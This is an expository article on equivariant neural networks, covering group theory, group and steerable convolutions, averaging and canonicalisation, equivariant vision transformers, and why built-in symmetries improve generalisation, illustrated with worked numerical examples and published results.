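# Equivariance in neural networks: how built-in symmetries help with transformed inputs, and why recurrent networks fail on moving ones

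## What does it mean for a network to respect a symmetry?

A function is equivariant when transforming its input changes its output in a matching, predictable way. This idea applies to neural networks, which are functions that pass their input through a series of layers. Each layer is a fairly simple calculation, and training adjusts the numbers in those calculations (the weights) until the outputs fit a set of examples. A designer who knows beforehand how the output should change when the input shifts or rotates can choose layers that behave that way whatever the weights are.

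If a photograph of a cat is shifted three pixels to the right, nearly every pixel value changes, but the picture still shows a cat. A classifier, which returns a single label for the whole image, should therefore return the same label. A segmentation network labels each pixel as cat or background, so its output is a mask the size of the image, and the mask must shift with the cat. Gerken, Aronsson and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Deep Learning and Equivariant Neural Networks*, add object detection as a more complicated case. A detector returns a class and a bounding box for each object, and if the image rotates, the box must both move and turn.

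A symmetry is a transformation that leaves the relevant property of an object unchanged, and which property is relevant depends on the task. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) notes that a mirrored image of a tissue slide is as valid as the original, because a technician can put the slide under the microscope either way up, but a mirrored road sign may mean something else. In *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, Dinh and Deny (2026) left the digit 9 out of their dataset of rotated handwritten digits because a rotated 9 looks like a 6.

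### Groups, actions and orbits

The transformations of interest come in groups, which are sets of transformations that one can compose and undo. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) lists the four conditions for a group. Applying one transformation after another gives a transformation that is also in the set. In a chain of three, it makes no difference which neighbouring pair one combines first. The set contains an identity, which changes nothing. Each transformation has an inverse in the set that undoes it.

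All whole-number shifts of an image form a group, since two shifts combine into another shift and every shift can be undone by an opposite one. The four rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees also form a group. The shifts of at most four pixels do not, because two four-pixel shifts in the same direction make a shift of eight. The order of transformations in a group can matter. For example, rotating a picture by 90 degrees and then mirroring it gives a different result from mirroring it first.

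A group on its own only records how transformations combine. A group action specifies what each one does to a particular kind of object. The survey *Geometric Algebra for Neural Networks* (2026) states the two requirements: the identity must leave every object alone, and acting with h and then with g must give the same result as acting once with their composition gh. For images the action takes a little care. Treat an image as a function f that assigns a brightness f(x) to each position x. The transformed image is then

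(g·f)(x) = f(g⁻¹x),

where g⁻¹ is the inverse of g. For a shift by t this reads f(x − t). After a shift of three places to the right, the value at position 5 is the value that used to be at position 2, so one finds the new value by going backwards.

The orbit of an input is the set of everything the group's transformations can turn it into. The orbit of a photograph under quarter turns has four members, or fewer if the picture looks the same after a quarter or half turn.

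With these terms the definition fits on a line. In the notation of Keller (2025), in *Flow Equivariant Recurrent Neural Networks*, a network Φ is equivariant with respect to a group G when

Φ[g·f] = g·Φ[f] for every g in G and every input f.

Here f is the input, g is one transformation from the group, the dot is the action, and Φ[f] is what the network returns for f. The left side transforms the input and then runs the network, the right side runs the network on the original input and then transforms the output, and the equation requires the two results to be equal. The two dots can be different operations, because inputs and outputs can be different kinds of object. For the segmentation network, both are shifts of a grid. For a network that predicts the forces in a molecule from the positions of its atoms, the left dot rotates the positions and the right dot rotates the forces.

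Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which transforming the input leaves the output unchanged, so Φ[g·f] = Φ[f] for every transformation g. For example, a network that predicts a molecule's total energy should be invariant to rotation, since rotating the molecule does not change its energy.

Terminology varies between fields and authors. *Geometric Deep Learning* notes that signal-processing textbooks use "shift-invariant" for what this literature calls "shift-equivariant". *Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (Esteves, 2020) mentions that some authors use "equivariant" only when the group acts the same way on inputs and outputs, and "covariant" otherwise.

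### One filter, checked by hand

The standard example of an equivariant operation is filtering. Take a signal with six positions, numbered 0 to 5 and joined at the ends, so that position 0 is the right-hand neighbour of position 5. The filter multiplies the value at the left neighbour by 1, the value at the position itself by 2 and the value at the right neighbour by −1. The output at each position is the sum of these three products. With the signal (0, 1, 3, 0, 0, 0), the output at position 2 is 1×1 + 2×3 − 1×0 = 7.

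| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Signal after filtering | −1 | −1 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Signal after a shift of one place | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Shift, then filter | 0 | −1 | −1 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Filter, then shift | 0 | −1 | −1 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The last two rows agree, and they would agree for any signal, any filter and any shift. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, give the general argument in a few lines. Write ψ for the filter and [f ⋆ ψ](x) = Σ f(y) ψ(y − x) for its output at position x, where the sum runs over all positions y. If the signal shifts by t, then

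Σ f(y − t) ψ(y − x) = Σ f(y) ψ(y + t − x) = Σ f(y) ψ(y − (x − t)).

The first step only renames the positions in the sum, replacing y by y + t. The final expression is the original output at position x − t, which is the original output shifted by t. The argument requires the filter to have the same three numbers at every position.

The equality also requires the ends of the grid to join up, or the signal never to reach them. It can fail if values pushed past the end vanish and the filter reads zeros outside the grid. Shifting the signal four places then pushes the 3 off the grid and leaves only the 1, at position 5. Filtering the shifted signal gives 2 at that position, but filtering first and then shifting gives −1. Real images have edges, so the equality holds for them except for such edge effects.

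### The same check on a fully connected layer

In a fully connected layer every output has its own separate weight for every input. Three positions are enough to show the difference. Let the outputs be

- output 0 = 1×(input 0) + 2×(input 1) + 0×(input 2)
- output 1 = 0×(input 0) + 1×(input 1) + 1×(input 2)
- output 2 = 3×(input 0) + 0×(input 1) + 1×(input 2)

The signal (1, 0, 0) gives the output (1, 0, 3), which becomes (3, 1, 0) when shifted one place with the ends joined. Shifting the signal first, to (0, 1, 0), gives (2, 1, 0) instead. The two results differ at position 0, where the first has 3 and the second has 2.

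The check fails because a value at position 0 reaches the outputs through the weights 1, 0, 3, while the same value at position 1 goes through the unrelated weights 2, 1, 0. It would succeed if the second set were the first moved along by one place (3, 1, 0) and the third set were moved along again (0, 3, 1). A weight matrix with this pattern is called circulant. *Geometric Deep Learning* points out that a matrix commutes with shifts if and only if it is circulant, and that multiplying by a circulant matrix is the same as filtering with wrap-around. So filtering, usually called convolution, is the only kind of linear layer on such a signal that is equivariant to shifts. Training could in principle give a fully connected layer circulant weights, but nothing in the layer's design ensures this.

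The restriction also reduces the number of weights. A fully connected layer from six positions to six has 36 weights, a circulant one has 6, and the filter above has 3.

### What convolutional and recurrent networks compute

A convolutional network stacks such filters in two dimensions. Each filter covers a small patch of the image, say three pixels by three, with separate weights for each colour channel, and the layer computes the filter's weighted sum at every position. The resulting grid of numbers is called a feature map. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 feature maps, which the next layer treats as its input channels. Between filterings, the network applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, most often the rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This function treats all positions alike, so it also commutes with shifts. If two layers Φ₁ and Φ₂ are equivariant,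 so is their composition, because Φ₂[Φ₁[g·f]] = Φ₂[g·Φ₁[f]] = g·Φ₂[Φ₁[f]].

A segmentation network can keep the grid to the end. A classifier usually finishes with global pooling, which reduces each feature map to one number, such as its maximum. In the worked example the maximum is 7 both before and after the shift, so pooling turns equivariance into invariance. Pooling this way in an early layer would be a mistake because, as Cohen and Welling observe, invariant features no longer show whether an object's parts are arranged correctly. For example, eye and mouth detectors would both respond to a face with the mouth above the eyes.

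None of this carries over automatically from shifts to other transformations. Turning an image and then filtering it does not in general give the same result as filtering it and then turning it, so researchers developed group convolution, which compares the image with the filter in every pose the group allows. The rectifier can also fail to commute with rotations. Lippmann and Hamprecht take an arrow with components (1, 1) and turn it by 180 degrees, to (−1, −1). Rectifying the turned arrow gives (0, 0), whereas rectifying first and then turning gives (−1, −1). A function that works on each number separately commutes with a shift, which only moves numbers from place to place, but generally not with the rotation of an arrow, which changes the numbers themselves.

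A recurrent network processes a sequence, such as the frames of a video, one step at a time. It carries a memory from each step to the next, the hidden state, and in the simplest version the update is

hₜ₊₁ = σ(W hₜ + U fₜ).

Here fₜ is the input at time t, hₜ is the hidden state before that input arrives, U and W are the weights applied to the input and to the hidden state, and σ is a nonlinear function such as the rectifier. The weights are the same at every step. For example, with single numbers in place of frames, W = 0.5, U = 1 and a starting hidden state of 0, the inputs 4, 0, 2 produce the hidden states 4, 2, 3. The final 3 is the sum of the latest input, 2, and the first input halved twice, 1. A network that gives an answer at each step computes it from the current hidden state, and one that classifies the whole sequence normally uses the last hidden state.

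The hidden state can be a grid, with convolutions as W and U. If the initial hidden state is the same at all positions, shifting every frame by the same amount then shifts every hidden state by that amount. Keller proves this step by step along the sequence. The network is therefore equivariant to a static symmetry, a transformation that is the same for every frame. This result does not cover an input that moves from one frame to the next, for example along a flow, which is motion at constant velocity.

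### Two senses of generalisation

A network generalises when it gives correct outputs for inputs that were not in its training set. Researchers usually measure this by testing the network on a random part of the data held back from training. These examples are new, but they come from the same source as the training examples and vary in the same ways. A harder test uses transformations that were absent from training. Success on this test without further training is called zero-shot generalisation.

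A classifier can be accurate on the shifts it was trained on without being invariant to shifts. Dinh and Deny trained a small fully connected classifier on handwritten digits placed on random checkerboard backgrounds, with the digit shifted vertically by −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 pixels. On new digits at those same shifts, its accuracy was 78.5 to 83.3 per cent. Accuracy fell to 51.1 per cent at a shift of 6 pixels, 23.4 per cent at 8 and 13.6 per cent at 10. Guessing among the nine classes would give about 11 per cent. Rotation produced a similar drop. Accuracy was 74–79 per cent within the trained range of 72 degrees either way and 25–32 per cent beyond it. The shifts in this experiment wrap around, so a large one can leave the digit in two pieces at opposite edges, and a person might hesitate over some of those images too. But no part of the digit is lost, and a classifier invariant to these shifts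 would have scored the same at all of them.

Some recent experiments are designed around the distinction between seen and unseen transformations. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, train on small transformations and then report one score on a test set with transformations from the same range and another on a "generalization set" with larger ones. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, withhold one pose of one digit while showing the other digits in every pose. An unseen transformation can also be a combination of seen ones. Dinh and Deny trained with horizontal and vertical shifts separately and tested on both at once, and the same plain classifier's accuracy fell quickly there too.

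Group structure matters for the second kind of test because transformations compose. A shift of 10 pixels is outside the range of −4 to 4, but it equals 4 + 4 + 2, and a network whose layers satisfy the equivariance equation for the small shifts also satisfies it for any sum of them. An invariant network therefore gives the same label at a shift of 10 pixels as at 0, but whether that label is correct still depends on ordinary generalisation.

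## How are rotations and other symmetries built into a convolutional network?

An ordinary convolution does not commute with rotation. Cohen and Welling show that rotating an image by r and then filtering it gives the same result as filtering the original image with the filter rotated by r⁻¹ and then rotating the output by r. A single feature map therefore does not simply rotate with the image, but if a layer contains every rotated copy of a filter, the stack of feature maps as a whole is equivariant. Training might not produce such a set of filters, but their construction guarantees it by storing one filter and generating the rotated copies from it.

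### The lifting layer

Take the group of all combinations of whole-pixel shifts and quarter turns. Each member g turns a point y by r and then shifts it by t, so gy = ry + t. An ordinary layer computes one number for every shift of the filter. The first layer of a group-convolutional network computes one number for every g:

[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ f(y) ψ(g⁻¹y), summed over all pixels y.

Here f is the image and ψ is the filter. Colour images need a further sum over channels. By the rule for transformed images, ψ(g⁻¹y) is the filter transformed by g. The layer places the filter at each position in each of four orientations, so the output holds four numbers per position, one for each orientation. Adding an index over the group's transformations in this way is called lifting.

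Suppose a filter has weight 1 at its centre, 2 at the pixel to the right, and 0 elsewhere. Copies of it turned anticlockwise by 90, 180 and 270 degrees have the 2 above, to the left of and below the centre. The image has brightness 1 at its centre, 3 at the pixel to the right, and 0 elsewhere. At the image's centre, the unturned filter gives 1×1 + 2×3 = 7, and each turned copy gives 1. If the image is turned anticlockwise by 90 degrees, the 3 lies above the centre, and now the copy turned by 90 degrees gives 7.

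| Position in the original image | Responses at 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | Position after the quarter turn | Responses at 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 7, 1, 1, 1 | Centre | 1, 7, 1, 1 |
| Right of centre | 3, 3, 5, 3 | Above centre | 3, 3, 3, 5 |
| Left of centre | 2, 0, 0, 0 | Below centre | 0, 2, 0, 0 |

In every row, the same four numbers reappear, moved one place along the index, with the last number wrapping round to the front. So rotating the image rotates each of the four maps and cycles the index.

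### Group convolution and its proof

The next layer receives a function on the group instead of a picture, so its filter needs four planes as well, one for each orientation. The layer computes

[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ f(h) ψ(g⁻¹h), summed over all h in the group.

A quarter turn of this filter must both turn each plane and cycle the planes. If the first layer's filter responds to horizontal strokes, its quarter-turned copy responds to vertical ones. A second-layer filter for the letter L has positive weights for a vertical stroke above the corner point and for a horizontal stroke to its right. A quarter turn should produce a filter for an L on its side, with a horizontal stroke to the left of the corner point and a vertical stroke above it. Turning the planes without cycling them would put a vertical stroke on the left and a horizontal one above, which is not an L in any orientation.

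To prove equivariance, write L_u f for the feature map f after a transformation u, so that [L_u f](h) = f(u⁻¹h). Then:

1. [L_u f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ f(u⁻¹h) ψ(g⁻¹h), by the definitions of the layer and of the transformed map.
2. This equals Σ f(k) ψ(g⁻¹uk), after writing h = uk. As k runs once through the group, so does uk, and the sum keeps the same terms.
3. This equals Σ f(k) ψ((u⁻¹g)⁻¹k), because the inverse of u⁻¹g is g⁻¹u.
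4. This equals [f ⋆ ψ](u⁻¹g), by the definition of the layer at u⁻¹g.
5. This equals L_u[f ⋆ ψ](g), by the definition of the transformed map.

The argument uses only the fact that transformations compose and have inverses, so it also covers the larger group that adds mirror images to quarter turns and has eight poses at each position. The proof for the lifting layer is the same, with pixels y in place of h. Its second step requires u to map the pixel grid onto itself, as quarter turns do. A 45-degree turn does not, so networks built for finer angles are only approximately equivariant.

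### Nonlinearities and pooling

A transformation only rearranges the numbers in a lifted map, so the rectifier commutes with it, as it does with shifts. The failure with the rotated arrow doesn't occur here because the map holds one response per pose instead of the components of an arrow. The constant that a layer adds to its outputs must be the same for all four planes of a map. Otherwise, adding it before cycling the planes would give a different result from adding it after.

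Taking the maximum over a small neighbourhood is also equivariant. Networks usually then keep only every second position to shrink the maps. Cohen and Welling keep all four orientations at the remaining positions, so the layer stays equivariant to quarter turns and to shifts by multiples of two pixels.

A classifier reaches invariance in two steps. It first takes the maximum over the four orientations at each position, which gives a map with one number per position. When the input is turned, this map turns as an image does. The classifier then takes the maximum over positions, which gives a single number. In the worked example, that number is 7 both before and after the turn.

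### Weights, activations and computing time

An ordinary layer with 20 input channels, 20 output channels and filters of three by three pixels has nine weights for each pair of input and output channels, or 3,600 in all. A group convolution over quarter turns has four times as many weights per pair, one set for each orientation of the input, but the four output orientations share them.

| Layer with 3×3 filters | Weights | Numbers stored per position | Multiplications per position |
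|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 20 channels to 20 | 3,600 | 20 | 3,600 |
| Group, 5 maps of 4 orientations to 5 | 900 | 20 | 3,600 |
| Group, 10 maps of 4 orientations to 10 | 3,600 | 40 | 14,400 |

A designer can keep the total number of feature maps and use a quarter of the weights, or keep the number of weights, double the feature maps and quadruple the arithmetic. In their experiments, Cohen and Welling kept the number of weights roughly fixed by halving the number of learned filters for quarter turns and dividing it by about three when they included reflections. They generate the rotated filters by rearranging the stored weights, which takes almost no computation, and pass the enlarged set to a standard convolution routine.

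### The results of 2016

Their first test used rotated MNIST, a set of 62,000 handwritten digits turned by random angles, with 10,000 for training, 2,000 for choosing the design and 50,000 for testing. An ordinary network with seven convolutional layers had an error of 5.03 per cent. Replacing its layers with group convolutions over quarter turns, with about the same number of weights, reduced the error to 2.28 per cent. The best earlier result was 3.98 per cent. A third network, which discarded orientation information by taking the maximum over orientations after every layer, had an error of 3.21 per cent. This supports the view that a network should become invariant only near its end.

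The second test used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Cohen and Welling used group convolutions in place of ordinary ones in two existing designs, a plain nine-layer network and a 44-layer residual network (one that adds the input of a block of layers to its output).

| Network | Symmetries besides shifts | Weights | Error (%) | Error with flipped and shifted training images (%) |
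|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine layers | None | 1.37 million | 9.44 | 8.86 |
| Nine layers | Quarter turns | 1.37 million | 8.84 | 7.67 |
| Nine layers | Quarter turns and reflections | 1.22 million | 7.59 | 7.04 |
| 44 layers | None | 2.64 million | 9.45 | 5.61 |
| 44 layers | Quarter turns and reflections | 2.62 million | 6.46 | 4.94 |

The gains are consistent even though the dataset lacks full rotational symmetry, because the objects in its photographs are mostly upright. The compared networks were matched for number of weights, but the equivariant ones did more arithmetic per image. The table gives one error rate per network, with no measure of how much it varies between training runs. A wider 26-layer network reached an error rate of 4.19 per cent with group convolutions and 5.27 per cent without. The lower rate nearly matched the 4.17 per cent published for a network with five times as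 many weights.

Weiler and Cesa (2019), in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*, improved on these results, reaching 0.68 per cent test error on rotated MNIST with a network that used sixteen orientations.

### Why a linear equivariant layer must be a convolution

One might hope for some other linear layer that is equivariant without being a convolution. Cohen, Geiger and Weiler (2018), in *A General Theory of Equivariant CNNs on Homogeneous Spaces*, proved that there is none, under the heading "convolution is all you need". Their argument is short. A general linear layer on functions over a group has a separate weight κ(g, h) for every output place g and input place h:

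[Φf](g) = Σ κ(g, h) f(h).

Equivariance requires Σ κ(g, h) f(u⁻¹h) = Σ κ(u⁻¹g, h) f(h) for every u, g and f. Renaming the sum on the left, as in the proof above, turns it into Σ κ(g, uh) f(h). Since the two sides agree for every f, the weights themselves must agree, so κ(g, uh) = κ(u⁻¹g, h). Replacing g by ug gives

κ(ug, uh) = κ(g, h).

Setting u = g⁻¹ gives κ(g, h) = κ(e, g⁻¹h), where e is the identity, so the weight depends only on g⁻¹h. If we write the weight as ψ(g⁻¹h), the layer is a group convolution. For shifts on a ring of positions, this is the earlier result that the weight matrix must be circulant.

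Kondor and Trivedi (2018), in *On the Generalization of Equivariance and Convolution in Neural Networks*, considered networks that alternate linear maps with pointwise nonlinearities, where a compact group acts on the places in each layer. Finite groups are compact, and so are the rotations of a circle or a sphere. The group must be able to carry any place in a layer to any other, as rotations can with the points of a sphere. Under these conditions, a network is equivariant if and only if every linear map in it is a convolution in a suitably generalised sense. Kondor and Trivedi note that the analysis extends, with small changes, to shifts of an infinite plane, which are not compact. Esteves explains that the theorem of Cohen and colleagues covers a larger class of networks, in which a transformation may mix the numbers stored at one place, as a rotation mixes the components of an arrow.

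Kondor and Trivedi call a network equivariant only if every layer's output transforms in step with the input, so their theorem does not rule out networks that give invariant answers through non-equivariant inner layers. Both theorems also constrain only linear maps, so they do not rule out layers that are nonlinear throughout.

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues also explains why lifting is useful. If a layer takes an image and must return a single number per position that moves with the image, the filter has to satisfy ψ(rx) = ψ(x) for every rotation r. Such a filter looks the same in all orientations, so it cannot distinguish a horizontal edge from a vertical one. Weiler and Cesa used only such filters in a network equivariant to all rotations and reflections, which they trained on 12,000 rotated digits. Its error was 5.21 per cent, against 2.87 per cent for an ordinary convolutional network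 and 0.82 per cent for one with group convolutions over sixteen orientations. All three networks had roughly the same number of weights.

### Steerable networks: fewer numbers than poses

A group convolution over sixteen orientations stores sixteen numbers for every feature at every position, and handling continuous rotation this way would require infinitely many. Steerable networks instead store a few numbers from which one can calculate the response in any pose.

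The simplest case is a filter that measures how fast brightness changes in one direction. Let a be its response from left to right and b its response from bottom to top. The response in a direction at angle θ is a cos θ + b sin θ, so a and b determine the response at every angle. When the image rotates, the vector (a, b) rotates by the same angle.

The designer chooses in advance how the numbers of each feature mix. For each transformation g, a matrix ρ(g) describes the mixing. The number 1 describes a feature that does not change, such as brightness. A two-by-two rotation matrix describes an arrow. A matrix that permutes sixteen numbers describes an ordinary lifted feature, so group convolution is a special case. A filter assigns to each offset x a matrix k(x) of weights from input channels to output channels. The layer is equivariant when

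k(gx) = ρ_out(g) k(x) ρ_in(g)⁻¹ for every rotation or reflection g in the group and every offset x.

The condition ties the weights at a rotated offset to those at the original one. It is linear in k, so any weighted sum of solutions is also a solution. One can therefore calculate a basis of solutions before training and learn only the coefficients. After training, the filters are fixed, and the network runs as an ordinary convolutional network.

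*Steerable CNNs* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) developed this approach for the eight-element group of quarter turns and reflections. The size of the features depends on the chosen mixing rules and no longer on the size of the group. Effective designs used each weight about eight times as intensively as an ordinary layer. Trained on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, an ordinary residual network had an error of about 30 per cent, a steerable network with only lifted features had 26.75 per cent, and networks with only one of the more compact feature types had 30 to 40 per cent. The best design combined several types and had an error of 24.48 per cent.

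Compact features restrict the choice of nonlinearity. Applying a rectifier to an arrow's components breaks equivariance, so the network must use a function that changes only the arrow's length, or one that multiplies the arrow by a factor computed from rotation-invariant features. Weiler and Cesa compared 57 designs on rotated digits. Among the compact networks that treated continuous rotation exactly, those that changed only the arrow's length mostly had errors between 1.2 and 1.6 per cent, and those that multiplied by an invariant factor had errors of 1.0 to 1.1 per cent. None beat the 0.82 per cent error of the network that stored sixteen orientations. Adding orientations stopped helping much at about eight to twelve, so storing poses remains practical for flat images. The comparison kept the number of weights roughly constant, but not memory or computing time.

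### Averaging, and turning the input to a standard pose

It is also possible to leave the layers alone and make the network as a whole symmetric. Take any network φ and average its output over all transformed copies of the input:

φ̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ φ(g⁻¹x), where |G| is the number of transformations.

One way to build in quarter turns is to run the network on the image in four orientations and average the four answers. If the image arrives already turned, the network receives the same four copies in a different order, so the average is the same. If the output should turn with the image, as a mask should, each output is turned back before averaging. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) states that the averaged network is the closest equivariant function to the original one, measured by squared differences. The method needs one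 run of the network per transformation, so it is practical for four orientations and impossible for infinitely many.

*Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design* (2021) reduces the number of runs by averaging only over a small set of transformations F(x), called a frame, chosen for each input x. The network runs on g⁻¹x for each g in the frame. The frame has to turn with the input, so that F(ux) = uF(x). Each g in the frame of x then becomes ug in the frame of ux, and since (ug)⁻¹ux = g⁻¹x, the network receives exactly the same inputs as before. For a flat cloud of points centred on the origin, the frame could consist of the two rotations that carry the horizontal axis onto the cloud's longest axis. The network then runs twice, once on the cloud laid horizontally and once on that cloud turned by 180 degrees.

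If the frame has only one member, the method turns every input to a standard pose, which is called canonicalisation. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning*, showed that choosing a frame and choosing a set of standard forms are equivalent, and used this to design better frames. A drawback of canonicalisation is that a small change in the data can change the standard pose abruptly. In a nearly round cloud, moving one point slightly can swing the longest axis through a large angle, so the network receives a very different input.

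Averaging and canonicalisation work with any network. Its inner layers need not be equivariant, so the convolution theorems do not restrict them.

### Transformers

Many current vision models are transformers, which divide the image into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token. Their central operation, self-attention, replaces each token i with a weighted sum of value vectors, Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ. The vector vⱼ comes from token j, and the weight Aᵢⱼ depends on how well a "query" vector from token i matches a "key" vector from token j. Because the weights depend on the input, self-attention is not linear and the convolution theorems do not apply. *Equivariant non-linear maps for neural networks on homogeneous spaces* (Nyholm, Carlsson and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to such layers by letting the filter depend on the feature map. Convolution and several forms of attention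 are special cases of its formula.

Santos-Escriche and colleagues state that attention is equivariant if its weights are invariant and its value vectors are equivariant. If rotating the input multiplies every value vector by the same matrix R and leaves the weights unchanged, then Σⱼ AᵢⱼRvⱼ = R Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, so the output rotates with the input.

Ông and Bökman (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)*, build a transformer that meets this condition for any finite group of rotations and reflections. Each rotation or reflection mixes a token's values by a fixed rule, as it does with the features of a steerable network. The mixing matrices preserve lengths and angles, so the match between a query and a key stays the same when both are transformed. The map from pixels to tokens satisfies an equivariance constraint like the one on steerable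 filters. The learned position vectors for the patches must stay the same after the group has both moved the patches and acted on the vectors. For the nonlinearity, the model converts each token into values that the group only permutes, applies the function to each value, and converts back.

Ông and Bökman proved that, with a single set of attention weights per layer, the construction can express every equivariant map that ordinary self-attention can. They tested it, including a version with hexagonal patches and sixfold rotations, on aerial photographs with deliberately small training sets. Among models with the same number of weights, equivariance could improve accuracy, but the experiments were small and they call the results preliminary.

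*Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (2026) is closer to the 2016 construction. Its first layer lifts the patches, which adds an index to their features. Turning the image then moves each patch's features and cycles them along this index. Lifting multiplies the computation needed for attention, which is already large because the number of pairs of patches grows with the square of the image's area. *REViT-v2* (2026) limits attention to local windows, so the computation grows only in proportion to the area.

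## Why should a built-in symmetry improve generalisation?

A built-in symmetry carries the network's accuracy over to transformed inputs that were absent from training, and it can reduce the number of examples the network needs to become accurate. The argument for the first benefit is short and exact, but the saving in examples is harder to quantify because it depends on the learning method, the symmetry group and the amount of data.

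### Exact transfer to transformed inputs

Let Φ be a network, y(x) the true answer for an input x, and ℓ(a, b) the loss, a number that measures how far an output a is from an answer b. For every transformation g in the group:

1. ℓ(Φ[g·x], y(g·x)) = ℓ(g·Φ[x], y(g·x)), because the network is equivariant.
2. This equals ℓ(g·Φ[x], g·y(x)), because the true answer transforms in the same way.
3. This equals ℓ(Φ[x], y(x)), because transforming both arguments leaves the loss unchanged.

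So the error on the transformed input equals the error on the original. Each line relies on one assumption. The network must be exactly equivariant to the transformation being applied, so a network built for quarter turns has no guarantee at 45 degrees. The true answer must also respect the symmetry, which fails for digit labels because a 9 rotated by half a turn becomes a 6. Finally, the loss must stay the same when the prediction and the true answer are transformed together. This holds automatically for class labels, which the group leaves unchanged. It also holds for forces if the loss is the squared length of the difference between the predicted and true force vectors, but it would fail if the loss counted horizontal errors double.

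Under these three conditions, a network trained only on upright images performs exactly the same on test images rotated by a quarter turn as on the originals.

The same three-line argument also applies during training. For any setting of the weights, the loss on a training example is the same in every pose, so the gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the weights) is too. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) proves from this that an equivariant network trained by gradient descent learns the same solution from a dataset with a preferred pose as from a version containing every pose. Each example therefore has the same effect on training as its whole orbit. That suggests a group of four transformations helps as much as four times the data, but how close the benefit comes to this depends on how much of the learning problem the symmetry removes.

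### A predictor's symmetric part and its remainder

Older theory mostly gave worst-case bounds, which left open the possibility that ordinary training finds symmetric solutions by itself and building in the symmetry gains nothing. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, proved a benefit strictly greater than zero. Their proof starts by splitting a predictor into two parts.

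Averaging any predictor f over the group, as in the averaging method described earlier, gives its symmetric part f̄. The remainder is f⊥ = f − f̄. For example, if the input is two numbers and the group either swaps them or leaves them alone, the predictor f = 3x₁ + x₂ becomes x₁ + 3x₂ after a swap, so f̄ = 2x₁ + 2x₂ and f⊥ = x₁ − x₂. The remainder averages to zero over every orbit.

Suppose that the inputs come from a distribution that the group leaves unchanged, so that an input is as likely as its transformed copies. Then the average product of any symmetric function with the remainder is zero. In the invariant case the reason is simple: a symmetric function is constant along each orbit, and the remainder cancels out along it. Now let the target f* be symmetric too. The error splits as

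f* − f = (f* − f̄) − f⊥,

where f* − f̄ is symmetric. Squaring and averaging removes the cross term and leaves

mean of (f* − f)² = mean of (f* − f̄)² + mean of (f⊥)².

The remainder can only add error. If the target in the example is 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂, and the two inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared error is 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5 for f and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for f̄. The difference of 2 is the mean square of the remainder, x₁ − x₂. Label noise does not affect the result if it has mean zero and is independent of the inputs.

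The split applies to deep networks as well as this toy predictor, so averaging a trained network's answers over the group never raises its mean squared error under these conditions. But the split doesn't give the size of the remainder after training. If the network has learned the symmetry perfectly, the remainder is zero and averaging doesn't reduce the error.

### An exact formula for linear regression

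Elesedy and Zaidi calculated the expected remainder for least-squares linear regression. The predictor has one weight for each of d inputs and learns from n independent examples. When several sets of weights fit equally well, the method takes the one with the smallest norm. The inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance s², and the labels carry noise of variance σ². The target is a linear function with weights θ that is invariant under the group. The group acts by transformations that preserve lengths, such as rotations and reorderings.

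The formula depends on a number called dim A, which counts the independent directions in the space of weights that the symmetry rules out. The expected gap in test error between the least-squares predictor and its averaged version is

- σ² dim A / (n − d − 1), if n > d + 1;
- dim A × [s²‖θ‖² n(d − n) / (d(d − 1)(d + 2)) + σ² n / (d(d − n − 1))], if n < d − 1.

Here ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared target weights. The gap is infinite between d − 1 and d + 1 examples, because the method has just enough weights to fit the noise, and they become extremely large when it does.

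Suppose there are ten inputs, the noise variance is 1 and s²‖θ‖² = 10. If reordering the inputs never changes the answer, all ten weights must be equal, which leaves one free weight, so dim A = 9. If the only symmetry is that flipping the sign of the first input leaves the answer unchanged, the first weight must be zero, so dim A = 1.

| Examples | Gap for all reorderings | Gap for one sign change |
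|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.21 | 0.36 |
| 21 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 111 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

With 21 examples, the least-squares predictor has an expected error of 1.0 on top of the unavoidable noise. Averaging it over all reorderings removes nine tenths of that excess error, leaving 0.1. Fitting a single shared weight from the start would reduce it to 1/19, or about 0.05, so the formula understates what a built-in symmetry can achieve.

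The gain shrinks in proportion to 1/n once data are plentiful. Without noise, it disappears for n ≥ d, because least squares then recovers the target exactly, including its symmetry. The size of the group does not appear in the formula. The ten cyclic shifts of the inputs bring exactly the same gain as all 3,628,800 reorderings, because both groups force all ten weights to be equal.

For equivariant predictors with k outputs, dim A becomes dk minus the number of independent equivariant linear maps. For the earlier example of a layer from six positions to six, this gives 36 − 6 = 30. With 17 examples and noise of variance 1 in each output, averaging reduces the expected error by 3.0, from 3.6 to 0.6.

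### Kernel methods and the size of the group

The size of the group starts to matter when the predictor is nonlinear. Ten inputs have 55 products of two inputs, counting squares, and a quadratic predictor gives each product its own weight. Invariance to cyclic shifts leaves 6 of these weights free, and invariance to all reorderings leaves 2.

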